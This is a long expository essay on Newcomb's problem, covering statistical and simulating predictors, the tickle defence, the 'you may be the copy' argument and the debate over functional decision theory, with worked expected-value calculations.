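An outside observer can measure R from past forecasts, but the chooser needs the probability that the forecast is right in her own case, given everything she knows. In 1981 the philosopher Ellery Eells similarly distinguished a person's beliefs about a randomly selected chooser from her beliefs about herself, and only the latter should guide her choice.

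Neal therefore adds a condition, which he labels (k), that the two must agree. If B stands for everything the chooser knows,

P(forecast right | one box & B) = P(forecast right | both boxes & B) = R

B includes much that the predictor may not know. The chooser may know that she hated her decision theory course, that she has a headache, or that she leans towards taking one box but wants to think some more. The condition requires that none of this gives her a reason to trust the forecast more or less than an observer would. This condition is easier to accept when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she may suspect that she belongs to an unusual tenth of the population whom it misjudges, but at 99.99% she would have to think she is one of the one in ten thousand it gets wrong.

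The condition is stricter than EDT needs. With the usual sums, EDT recommends one-boxing if a one-boxer's chance of a full box exceeds a two-boxer's by more than 0.1 percentage points. The chooser's private knowledge can therefore move her a long way from R without changing EDT's recommendation, unless it makes the two probabilities almost equal.

### Choosing at random, and hesitating

One way to make them equal is to choose at random. Nozick's rules leave the box empty for anyone who does so. Neal thinks this rule is poorly motivated and compares it to a rule against using logarithms while thinking. He imagines that, without it, half the population take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, each using a device whose result nobody can foresee. A predictor who can tell the groups apart forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for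 everyone in the second. These forecasts are correct for 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both.

A woman who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the predictor forecast one-boxing for her and that the box is full. When she looks at the device, she will know that the forecast was right if the device selects one box and wrong if it selects both. Before she looks, she should think the forecast is 80% likely to be right, so a weaker version of Neal's condition holds. But her act no longer gives her any evidence about whether the box is full.

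For a follower of EDT, the evidence about what the box contains is now her choice of how to randomise. When she is choosing between the two probabilities of one-boxing, 0.8 goes with a full box and is worth $1,000,200 on average, and 0.2 goes with an empty box and is worth $800. Once she has settled on 0.8, EDT implies that she should ignore the device and take both boxes. If people regularly did that, the predictor's statistics would no longer describe them.

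People can also be hard to predict when they don't use a device. Suppose the sum in the transparent box rises in steps from one cent towards a million dollars. Nearly everyone would leave the cent, and nearly everyone would take a sum close to a million. Somewhere in between, each person hardly cares whether she takes the sum or leaves it, and a passing distraction may decide her choice. A predictor that knows only her age and schooling cannot foresee the distraction, so its accuracy for people at that point falls towards 0.5, however accurate it is for everyone else.

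This changes where a follower of EDT should switch to both boxes. If the predictor were right 90% of the time at every sum, she would switch when K reached $800,000. If it is right only 70% of the time about people who are close to switching, the threshold for them is $400,000. Since accuracy falls as K rises, she is indifferent when K equals the threshold for the predictor's accuracy at that sum.

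When K is only $1,000, few followers of EDT are close to indifference over the money, but many people are torn between the two arguments. If one person in nine is undecided, a predictor who is right about 95% of people with settled views and 50% of the undecided is right about 90% of people overall. A chooser who knows that she is undecided, and that the predictor does no better than chance with such people, should put the predictor's accuracy at 0.5, and EDT then recommends both boxes. She has to be quite sure of this, though, because EDT recommends one box if she thinks the predictor is right about even 51% of undecided people who take each option.

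### Forecasting from categories

Arif Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and José Luis Bermúdez has challenged defenders of its importance to describe a convincing real case in full. Neal responds by describing a predictor who uses only present technology.

This predictor sorts people into categories and bases its predictions on how often people in each category take one box. One category might be people who were born in North America, have not taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four such attributes give sixteen categories. An attribute can help predict choices without causing them. Height probably has little effect on how people reason, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men.

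The predictor has to learn by staging the problem with real money, since people may not act as they say they would. It has no skill at first, so it has to deceive its first subjects about its accuracy, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for it. People's choices may depend on the accuracy they have heard about, so the predictor tries different figures until it finds one it can achieve when people believe it. From then on, its claim is true. Neal thinks someone with ample funds and a willingness to deceive people could do this.

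In his main example, 80% of people are in one category, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in another, where 55% do. Among 1,000 people, this gives:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to forecast whatever most people in the chooser's category do. The predictor then forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and two-boxing for everyone in the larger. It correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers, an accuracy of 0.733, and 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 0.894.

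Neal wants the two accuracies to be equal, so the predictor has to randomise. It goes on forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category, and also does so for a randomly selected 13.9% of the larger one. It now recognises about five more one-boxers and wrongly forecasts one-boxing for about 105 more two-boxers, and both accuracies come to 0.770. This is the highest equal accuracy that the two categories allow. In general, if category i contains a share wᵢ of the population, a fraction qᵢ of its members take one box, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing for them with probability pᵢ, the accuracies are

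R₁ = Σ pᵢqᵢwᵢ / Σ qᵢwᵢ and R₂ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − qᵢ)wᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ)wᵢ

and the predictor looks for values of pᵢ that make them equal.

Making the accuracies equal simplifies the problem, but it lowers the share of all forecasts that are right from 87% to 77%, which is less than the 85% the predictor would achieve by forecasting two-boxing for everyone. EDT recommends one-boxing even without equal accuracies. It calculates that one-boxing is better by about $626,000 with the simple method and by about $540,000 after the adjustment.

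More attributes would allow better forecasts, but twenty give over a million categories, too many to count the people in each. Neal suggests a statistical model with 231 parameters, which assumes that the attributes interact only in pairs. The predictor could then group people by the model's estimates and count how often people in each group actually take one box, so that the forecasts would be reliable even if the model were wrong.

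### What the chooser must not know

A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), which Neal retells, shows how easy it can be to see what such a predictor bases its predictions on. An oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a single parent who needs the money, takes one box and wins $1 million. The next is a graduate student in philosophy. Cassandra has asked her only whether she is a philosophy student. The student explains that her choice cannot change what is in the box, takes both boxes with her classmates' approval, and leaves with $1,000.

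The student's behavior is consistent with EDT, although the story seems meant to make fun of two-boxers. She knows that Cassandra based the forecast on the fact that she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Before she chooses, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, so her options are $1,000 and nothing.

Neal repairs the story by making her a former military intelligence officer who has just started her degree and has never heard her classmates discuss the problem. If she thinks she is a typical philosophy student, her own choice is evidence of how the others choose, and so of the forecast. If she thinks her earlier career sets her apart, the evidence weakens again, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

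The example with two categories shows this numerically. Suppose a chooser knows she is in the larger category and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of its members. The box is then full with probability 0.139 whatever she does. One-boxing is worth about $138,500 and two-boxing about $139,500, so EDT and CDT agree. If she knows she is in the smaller category, and how the predictor treats it, she can be certain the box is full.

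But suppose she knows every number in the scheme but not which category she is in, which is plausible if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants. Her act is now evidence about her category. Of the people who take one box, 73% are in the smaller category, compared with 11% of those who take both. For her, as for an observer, the probability of a full box is therefore 0.77 if she takes one box and 0.23 if she takes both, so EDT recommends taking one box.

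The evidential case can also survive if she knows her category but not how its members choose. Her own choice is then her only evidence about them, so taking one box raises her estimate of how many of them do the same, and therefore her probability that the predictor expected her to. Neal shows that she should trust the forecast as much as an observer does if the categories are equally common and she has no reason to expect their members to behave differently from each other. If the categories are not equally common, her trust should differ from the observer's. For example, if the predictor's accuracy is 0.7, the categories contain 80% and 20% of the population, and she has no prior opinion about how either behaves, she should give the forecast a 0.717 chance of being right if she is in the larger category and a 0.631 chance if she is in the smaller.

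Private knowledge has a similar effect. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor is again right 70% of the time, and the chooser knows she has a trait that a fifth of the population shares and the predictor has not considered. She should lower her probability that the forecast is right to 0.562. In his most lopsided example, a person in the rarer of two categories has definite expectations about how each category behaves. She gives the forecast a 0.769 chance of being right if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both.

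Neal counts both cases as failures of his condition, and strictly they are, but EDT still recommends taking one box in each. For the chooser with the unusual trait, the expected gain from one-boxing under EDT is about $123,000. The person in the lopsided example thinks the box is probably full whatever she does, but the probability is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, so her expected gain from one-boxing is still about $55,000. Realistic cases in which EDT and CDT disagree are therefore probably easier to construct than Neal's strict condition suggests. The disagreement disappears when the chooser knows, in effect, how the predictor treats people like her.

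### Feeling which way one leans

Some philosophers argue that a rational chooser always knows enough about herself for EDT to recommend both boxes. They usually begin with an example about smoking. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher urged scientists to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene both inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Jeffrey supposes that smokers with the bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of getting cancer, while those with the good version have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. A smoker who thinks it 30% likely that she has the bad version then has a 9.3% chance of cancer if she continues and a 2.5% chance if she quits. Quitting is the better news, so a simple application of EDT tells her to quit.

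If she knew which version of the gene she had, her chance of cancer would be 20% or 1% whether or not she smoked. The gene would screen off her smoking from the cancer, so EDT would let her smoke if she enjoyed it. In what is called the "tickle defence" of EDT, Eells suggested that she doesn't need a genetic test. The gene can make her smoke only by giving her a craving, and she can feel the craving. The craving is already evidence that she has the harmful version, and lighting the cigarette adds no further evidence.

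Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state of the world, and T a complete description of the chooser's beliefs and desires. Since C can affect the act only through her beliefs and desires,

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

She knows T, so for her the act is independent of the cause. Independence runs both ways, so the act is no evidence about the cause, and therefore none about the state:

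P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever the predictor detected at the examination. Suppose it detected the chooser's initial inclination, and that 90% of people act on theirs. If half of people lean each way, the predictor is 90% accurate for a chooser who cannot feel her inclination. A chooser who can feel it knows that the opaque box is full if she leans towards taking one box and empty if she leans towards taking both. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, whichever way she leans.

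The argument needs the feeling to be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose she is 95% sure that she leans towards one box. Taking one box then raises her probability of a full box to 0.994, and taking both lowers it to 0.679, so one-boxing is still ahead by about $315,000 under EDT. EDT would favour both boxes only if her doubt about her inclination fell to about one in 9,000. Because M is so much larger than K, even slight doubt about her inclination gives her choice considerable value as evidence. Few people know their inclinations that well, particularly in an unfamiliar situation.

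A further objection is that the predictor may consider where her thinking will end. Two people who feel the same initial pull towards one box may choose differently because one of them took a philosophy course. If the predictor has noticed that such courses change how people decide, she learns only part of what the predictor knows by feeling that pull.

Eells, whom Khan quotes, replies that the common cause does not change a rational person's decision rule. Such a person believes that her training and whatever else made her rational will overwhelm any such influence, and that the cause can affect her only by changing the beliefs and desires to which she applies the rule. Neal answers that this would require everyone involved to be perfectly rational and never mistaken about which decision theory is correct. The long dispute over Newcomb's problem makes that hard to believe. If it were true,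 everyone would make the same choice, and the predictor's task would be trivial.

Neal describes a version of the smoking case to show what Eells leaves out. Everyone has the same desire to smoke and knows from randomised trials that smoking is harmless, yet smokers get cancer more often. The difference in who smokes can only come from how people decide, so presumably some lesion both causes cancer and draws people to a decision rule such as CDT. Nobody feels a craving that would reveal the lesion before they choose. Ahmed rejects this as absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking should also do so in people who have never heard of the correlation, and their decision rule would not affect whether they smoke. This objection is fair for any realistic lesion but weaker for Newcomb's problem, since everyone who faces the boxes knows the set-up and wants the money, and people still choose differently.

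A chooser might screen off this influence too, by working out which rule she follows and what it recommends. But by then she has nearly decided, so later versions of the defence look at what happens during deliberation. Jeffrey's earlier proposal, ratificationism, judges each act by the probabilities the chooser expects to have once she has decided on it. If she has decided on one box, she expects the opaque box to be full and would do better to take both, whereas if she has decided on both, she has no reason to change her mind. Jeffrey later noted that this test fails in certain cases.

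In *Decision*, Jeffrey models the process with an urn of tickets marked "1" and "2", in unknown proportions. The choice and the forecast are independent draws from this urn. At first, the chooser considers every proportion equally likely, which makes the forecast right with probability 2/3, and EDT favors taking one box by about $332,000. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that nearly all the tickets are of one kind, so her choice becomes weaker evidence about the forecast. EDT switches to both boxes only when she is about 99.9% sure of what she will do. It switches even if she is sure she will take one box, so only a chooser who becomes sure she will take both can finish deliberating without wanting to change her mind.

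In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Khan describes, the chooser gradually moves towards the act with the higher expected value, recalculating as her own leaning gives her new evidence about the box. Simon Huttegger combined this with Eells's idea, so that she gains full knowledge of her beliefs and desires only as she deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, the followers of EDT in Huttegger's model end up taking both boxes. Khan proves that this result doesn't depend on exactly how they acquire the self-knowledge. The result does depend on this in Death in Damascus, where a woman must choose a city in which to hide from Death, who has probably predicted where she will go. The deliberative models therefore resolve the complaint that nobody begins with complete self-knowledge, but they don't help a chooser who has to act while she is still unsure of herself. On Jeffrey's figures, a doubt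 of one in a hundred is enough for EDT to recommend one box.

### Neal's case for both boxes

Neal accepts that EDT recommends one box when the forecast rests on categories and the chooser cannot see through it, and he thinks this counts against EDT. He starts with the smoker. Nearly everyone would allow the smoker to smoke, but Neal doubts that the tickle defence is the real reason. He thinks the reason is that people can see that the gene causes both the craving and the cancer, and that quitting would not remove the gene. He thinks the same reason applies when a lesion affects the decision rule, and when a mixture of upbringing, genes and reading affects both the chooser and the people in the predictor's statistics.

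Neal illustrates the mixture with a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Norwegians are mostly Protestant and have read *Peer Gynt*, and the Italians are mostly Catholic and have read *The Divine Comedy*. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church rolls, the library records or everyone's bowling scores. A resident who reaches for both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty, but she doesn't know which of these influences connects her choice with the forecast. Neal argues that if she knew all the connections, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the connections were, so she should also take both when she doesn't know them. He suspects that one-boxers are misled because there are too many possibilities to picture, whereas the smoker's case has only two.

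John Pollock made a similar argument in 2010 about a predictor that bases its forecast on a single gene. The chooser would take both boxes whichever variant a test revealed, so she should take both without the test and should not pay $500 for it.

Ahmed replied that the chooser faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so it can be rational to take one box then and both boxes afterwards. Calling this difference irrelevant because the causal facts stay the same assumes that only causal facts matter, which is what the two sides disagree about.

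This seems right up to a point, but the step from "both boxes, whatever I learned" to "both boxes now" is the dominance argument again, and people who reject that argument don't have to accept it just because the predictor is realistic. Neal adds that, in the case where the lesion affects the decision rule, a follower of EDT would pay for a test and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. With the boxes, however, she would not buy the test. If the predictor is right 80% of the time and the box is equally likely to be full or empty, taking one box now is worth $800,000 under EDT. Paying $500 for the test and then taking both is worth $500,500, provided that buying the test is not itself evidence about the gene. She would refuse the test even if it were free. That is awkward for EDT, which is already known to recommend avoiding news in some cases, but it gives her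 no reason to waste the $500.

Neal's realistic predictors remove one excuse for taking one box. A person might take one box because she thinks a mysterious being could somehow see her choice, but she can't say this of a predictor that has only a list of bowling scores. If she still takes one box, she has to give the statistics themselves as her reason.

### One forecast for everybody

Neal tests whether they are a good reason by removing the last personal element from the forecast. In his impersonal version of the problem, the predictor uses a sample of the population to find out whether most people take one box or both. It fills the opaque box for every chooser if most take one, and leaves it empty for every chooser if most take both. You know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice. Like the predictor who always forecasts two-boxing, this one makes the same forecast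 for everyone, but you do not know which forecast.

If you have no idea which way the majority goes and think of yourself as typical, your own choice is evidence. You begin by thinking the two possibilities equally likely. A typical person takes one box with probability 0.8 if one-boxers are the majority and 0.2 if they are not. Given that you take one box, the probability that the box is full is therefore

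(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same calculation, the probability that the opaque box contains the million is 0.2 if you take both boxes. An ordinary predictor with an accuracy of 0.8 gives the same probabilities, and EDT favors taking one box by $599,000 in expected value. Yet an observer would find the predictor right about everyone who makes one choice and wrong about everyone who makes the other.

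Neal introduces this case because two-boxers in it are always richer than one-boxers, so nobody can ask them why they aren't rich. If most people take one box, everyone's opaque box is full, and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If most people take both, everyone's opaque box is empty, and two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. Two-boxers expect to be poor and one-boxers expect to be rich, but only because each takes her own choice as a sign of what most people do.

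An evidentialist can restore that argument by looking at more than one population. Imagine a hundred towns of equal size. In half of them 80% of people take one box, and in the other half 80% take both. Across all the towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, because most one-boxers live in towns where the boxes are full. A chooser who doesn't know which sort of town she lives in can say that these averages apply to her. The causal theorist will answer that she cannot move to another town by taking only one box, and that in every town two-boxers get $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours.

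## Predictors that read or simulate the chooser's reasoning

A predictor could also simulate the chooser's reasoning. This requires no statistics about other people, unlike a forecast from traits such as schooling or brain size, which depends on how people with the same traits have chosen. At the examination, the predictor measures the chooser's brain and surroundings in great detail. It then runs a copy of her deliberation, faster than she can think, and puts M in the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. An argument that would change her mind while she deliberates should change the copy's mind too.

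Neal believes that only a simulation could reach an accuracy as high as 0.9999. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface, or on whether a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and a predictor could not foresee that by sorting people into categories. He is not sure that a simulation could predict it either. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state, and nobody knows whether thought depends only on coarser features that a device could measure. He guesses that a close copy is possible in principle, but that for some people it would have a significant chance of choosing differently. A computer program would be far easier to copy, but Neal treats a program's choice as a separate problem, because Newcomb's problem is about what human beings should do.

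### You may be the copy

In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a reliable predictor would have to run a copy of the chooser, because she can base her decision on anything in her head. He imagines a chooser who remembers a summer camp, counts the letters in three things she associates with it, and takes one box because the total is odd. A predictor that could foresee this could foresee everything else about her, so Aaronson calls predicting her choice "you-complete".

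He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so the predictor has created a second you, and you can't tell which one you are. Pinching yourself doesn't help, because the copy does the same. If you are the copy, nobody has filled the box yet, and your choice will determine whether the million goes in. One-boxing may therefore cause the million to be there without any influence backwards in time. David Lewis had suggested in 1979 that the best way to predict a choice would be to make a replica of the chooser, but Neal notes that Lewis did not consider that the chooser might be the replica.

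Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* applies the argument to an automaton that collects puppies. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if a perfect simulation of the automaton opens only box A, and one if the simulation opens both boxes. The automaton and its simulation run the same program on the same inputs, so neither can tell whether it is the automaton or the simulation. Both open only box A, and the automaton gets three puppies instead of the two it would get if both opened both boxes.

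For the usual boxes, let s be the chooser's credence (her subjective probability) that she is the copy. Assume for now that she wants the real person to have as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is. The real person's winnings are:

| | You are real, and the copy took one box | You are real, and the copy took both | You are the copy, and the real you will take one box | You are the copy, and the real you will take both |
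|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | M | $0 | M | M + K |
| Take both boxes | M + K | K | $0 | K |

Taking both boxes is better by K in the first two columns, and taking one is better by M in the last two, so neither act dominates. CDT weights these differences by the chance of being the copy and the chance of being real. One-boxing is ahead by

s × M − (1 − s) × K

which is positive when

s > K/(M + K)

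With the usual sums, this threshold is about 0.001. For the automaton, it is 1/3, because its choice gains two puppies if it is the simulation and loses one if it is not.

Neal sets s at 1/2, assuming that nothing the chooser knows makes either possibility more likely. CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,500, whatever the accuracy. EDT favours it by $999,000 × R, almost twice as much when R is close to 1. EDT's figure is larger because it also treats her one-boxing as evidence that her other self does the same, whereas CDT counts only the effect of her own act.

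The arithmetic also works if she doesn't know how the predictor works, although Neal assumes that she does. If she thinks there is some chance that the predictor runs a conscious copy of her, and that in that case she is equally likely to be the copy or the original, then s, her probability of being the copy, is half that chance. CDT recommends taking one box once she puts the chance that the predictor runs such a copy above about 0.2%.

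### Imperfect copies

The copy's choice may not fully determine what goes into the box. Neal mentions a careless assistant who sometimes fills it wrongly. Let d be the amount by which the probability of a full box rises if the copy takes one box and not both. CDT now favours one box when

s × d × M > (1 − s) × K

If the assistant makes a mistake 10% of the time in either direction, d is 0.8. The credence that the chooser needs stays small unless the copy's choice has very little effect:

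| Effect of the copy's choice on the chance of a full box (d) | Credence of being the copy above which CDT one-boxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |

A copy may also think differently from the original. This may lower s, but it doesn't lower d, because the copy's choice still determines what the predictor puts in the box. Suppose the predictor runs a crude model of how she weighs the arguments, and she has a headache and can see the room, while the model has neither experience. She then knows that she is not the model, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, even if the model predicts her choice very well. The argument therefore needs a copy that she couldn't tell from herself, and Neal thinks a copy that good would hardly ever choose differently from her.

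### Consciousness, shared aims and the rules of the problem

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of how its states work together, whatever it is made of. Someone who is sure that a simulation has no experiences can be sure she isn't one. Her s is zero, and Neal would treat the forecast like one based on her traits, so CDT recommends both boxes. But this result requires near certainty. A chooser who gives functionalism only a 1% chance, and would give even odds to being the copy if it were true, has an s of 0.005, five times the threshold.

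Some readers of Aaronson's blog doubted that prediction requires a complete copy. One pointed out that the predictor has to foresee only which boxes a person takes, which might involve only a small part of her brain. Aaronson replied that she could base her choice on any memory. So a predictor that must be right about every possible chooser needs a complete copy, but one that only has to be right most of the time does not, since few people choose that way. The same reader added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew and accepted it. It would then predict one-boxing without simulating anyone, so people who accepted the solution would be wrong to think they might be copies.

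For CDT to recommend taking one box, the copy must also care about the real person's money. A copy presumably stops existing soon after it chooses, so if the chooser is the copy and cares only about her own fate, she has nothing to gain from her choice. She should therefore decide as if she were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference to the real person bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and the copy can never be sure that it isn't the real person. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves.

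The argument needs much less concern than this. If s is 1/2 and d is 1, then supposing she is the copy, she needs to care only a thousandth as much about the real person's money as she would about her own. However, under Neal's rules for the problem, participants don't care what other participants receive. If the copy counts as another participant, even this slight concern breaks the rule, so Neal has to regard the copy and the real person as almost one person.

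Neal also requires the chooser to be certain about the set-up, including that the predictor has already filled the box. A person who may be a copy is not certain of this. Neal accepts that one might therefore refuse to call the case a Newcomb problem, but he thinks no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be possible. If the case does count, CDT and EDT both recommend taking one box. He concludes that, either way, the appeal of one-boxing at very high accuracy is no evidence for EDT. This follows only if near-perfect accuracy requires a conscious copy, which the blog readers' objections make less certain.

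### Functional decision theory

CDT recommends one box in these cases only because the chooser doesn't know whether she is the real person or the copy. Suppose she learns that the clock in the copy's room was green, and the clock in front of her is red. She now knows she is real, so CDT recommends taking both boxes, although the forecast is as accurate as before. Functional decision theory (FDT) still recommends taking one box.

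In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the theory that a chooser should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function from beliefs and goals to acts. She should choose the output that would have the best results wherever the function operates. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, although neither affects the other. Her decision function may likewise operate both in her own head and in the predictor's model of her.

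Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies what a calculator in Paris displays, her notes depend on the calculation both causally and subjunctively. A coincidence does not count as dependence. If the calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

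They write EDT, CDT and FDT in a single form:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × u(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, and P(a ↪ o) is the probability of o in the hypothetical case where the chooser does a. The theories differ in how they construct this case. EDT uses the probability of o given a. CDT changes only the physical act and its effects. FDT changes only the output of the decision function and everything that subjunctively depends on it.

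*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Levinstein, describes subjunctive dependence in terms of implementations of the same function, which must all give the same result. A noisy copy does not quite fit this description, since it sometimes gives a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that errors weaken the dependence without removing it, just as a calculator that occasionally malfunctions is still a good guide to what another will show. If the model is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent reasons that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if she takes only that box, and 99% likely to be empty if she takes both. FDT therefore values the two choices exactly as EDT does.

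More generally, if a different output would change the chance of a full box by d, FDT favours taking one box when d × M > K. If the model is equally accurate for both choices and this accuracy comes entirely from reproducing her reasoning, d equals 2R − 1, and the threshold for R is again 0.5005. The model need not be conscious, and the chooser need not wonder whether she is the model. Notes on scratch paper could serve as the model if they represented her reasoning well enough.

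In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the chooser and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the same stakes as in Newcomb's problem. Because the lesion does not represent her reasoning, a follower of FDT keeps the probability of cancer the same whether she imagines smoking or refraining, and so she smokes. FDT therefore recommends both one-boxing and smoking, which neither CDT nor EDT does.

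Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives a reason for separating the cases, and a causal theorist can accept it. If a follower of CDT could commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examined her, she would, because the predictor would detect the commitment and fill the box. But if she learned that a gene causes both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, she would not commit herself to avoiding gum, because the commitment would not change whether she has the gene.

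FDT's main technical difficulty is that logic determines a function's output. If the chooser's function yields "both boxes", there is no possible world in which the same function yields "one box" from the same inputs, yet FDT requires her to consider what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be necessarily true. The comparison is reasonable for a chooser who doesn't yet know what her function will yield, but less helpful once she is sure of the answer and still has to compare it with the alternative.

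### Whether the predictor's method should matter

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve the chooser's decision function. For example, the predictor might know only the chooser's nationality, and that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box the chooser's favourite colour, knowing she will find it hard to leave behind. On the natural reading, FDT treats these forecasts like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. But FDT's supporters had presented one-boxing as a reason to adopt the theory, and the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

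| How the predictor makes its forecast | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conscious copy the chooser cannot tell from herself | one box | one box | one box |
| An accurate model with no consciousness | both | one box | one box |
| A trait the chooser doesn't know she has | both | one box | both |

FDT's recommendation depends little on how accurate the predictor is. FDT recommends taking both boxes if the predictor is right 90% of the time by relying on some trait of the chooser, but only one box if the predictor is right 51% of the time by running a poor simulation of the chooser's reasoning.

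MacAskill also argues that no sharp line separates the two methods. Suppose some physical process makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose an agent looks at the process, works out that someone will take one box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably want that person to take one box. Agents who understand what they are doing only partly, or hardly at all, fall between these cases. At some point, a tiny change in the agent's sophistication would switch FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

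In reply, one can accept that FDT recommends taking both boxes when the prediction is based on a trait, as Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the motivation for FDT, but his nationality example exaggerates the loss. EDT also recommends taking both boxes to a woman who knows that she is Scottish and how the predictor treats Scots, so the two theories disagree only if she doesn't know one of these things. Nationality is also like the gene under Yudkowsky's test about binding oneself, because resolving to take one box doesn't change a person's nationality.

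However, this reply weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT, which is that its followers end up with more of what they want. If a hidden trait makes the predictor 90% accurate, one-boxers still end up far richer on average, and FDT's followers are among the two-boxers. They would have to say that these averages are a poor guide because their choice doesn't affect the forecast, which is what causal theorists say about the original problem.

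FDT's defenders can also point out that CDT's verdict changes abruptly. A small change in a machine's wiring could determine whether it fills the box before or after the choice, and CDT recommends taking both boxes in the first case and only one in the second. So an abrupt change in verdict is not enough to refute a theory. But a causal theorist can explain that the wiring matters because it determines whether the choice affects the money. FDT's defenders need an equally good explanation of why it matters that a predictor computes the chooser's function.

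The jump would shrink if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, as Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of noisy models suggests. As d falls, the advantage of one-boxing falls smoothly, and the verdict changes only when the two choices are worth the same. Uncertainty about the predictor's method has a similar effect. Suppose the chooser thinks the predictor has a chance m of running a model with an accuracy of 0.99, and otherwise uses a trait. FDT favours one box when m × 0.98 × M > K, or when m is above about 0.1%. FDT's advice will therefore usually match EDT's when the chooser is unsure how the predictor works.

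This answers MacAskill only if the degree of dependence can be measured. The faulty calculator example shows that one machine can remain good evidence about another, but a trait also provides evidence. If a predictor combines a sketch of the chooser's reasoning with her nationality and is right 70% of the time, applying FDT requires knowing how much of that accuracy comes from the sketch.

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact to measure. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same abroad as it does here, but the same function if its meaning is reversed there. Changing the interpretation changes nothing physical about the machines, so MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the chooser's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

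An early reply posted below his critique says that FDT was partly vague by design and recommends updateless decision theory as a more definite version. That theory selects the policy with the highest expected value according to the probabilities the chooser held before observing anything. The reply concedes that the theory doesn't yet handle uncertainty about logic, which is where the problem of the calculators arises. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) also grants that FDT's definitions may have problems and aims to build better-defined variants. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, had raised similar difficulties as a referee for a journal that rejected Yudkowsky and Soares's article. Until someone can say which physical processes count as computing a person's decision, FDT will give clear advice about predictors that use detailed simulations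 or obvious traits, but not about many of those in between.

### Predictors that respond to a policy

The difficulty disappears if the set-up itself states how the forecast depends on the chooser's policy, meaning the probability with which she takes each option. Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises does not apply here. Aaronson considers a predictor who cannot foresee the result of a coin toss but knows its odds. If the chooser takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p, and her average winnings are

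p × M + (1 − p) × K

This is highest when p is 1, so randomising doesn't help her.

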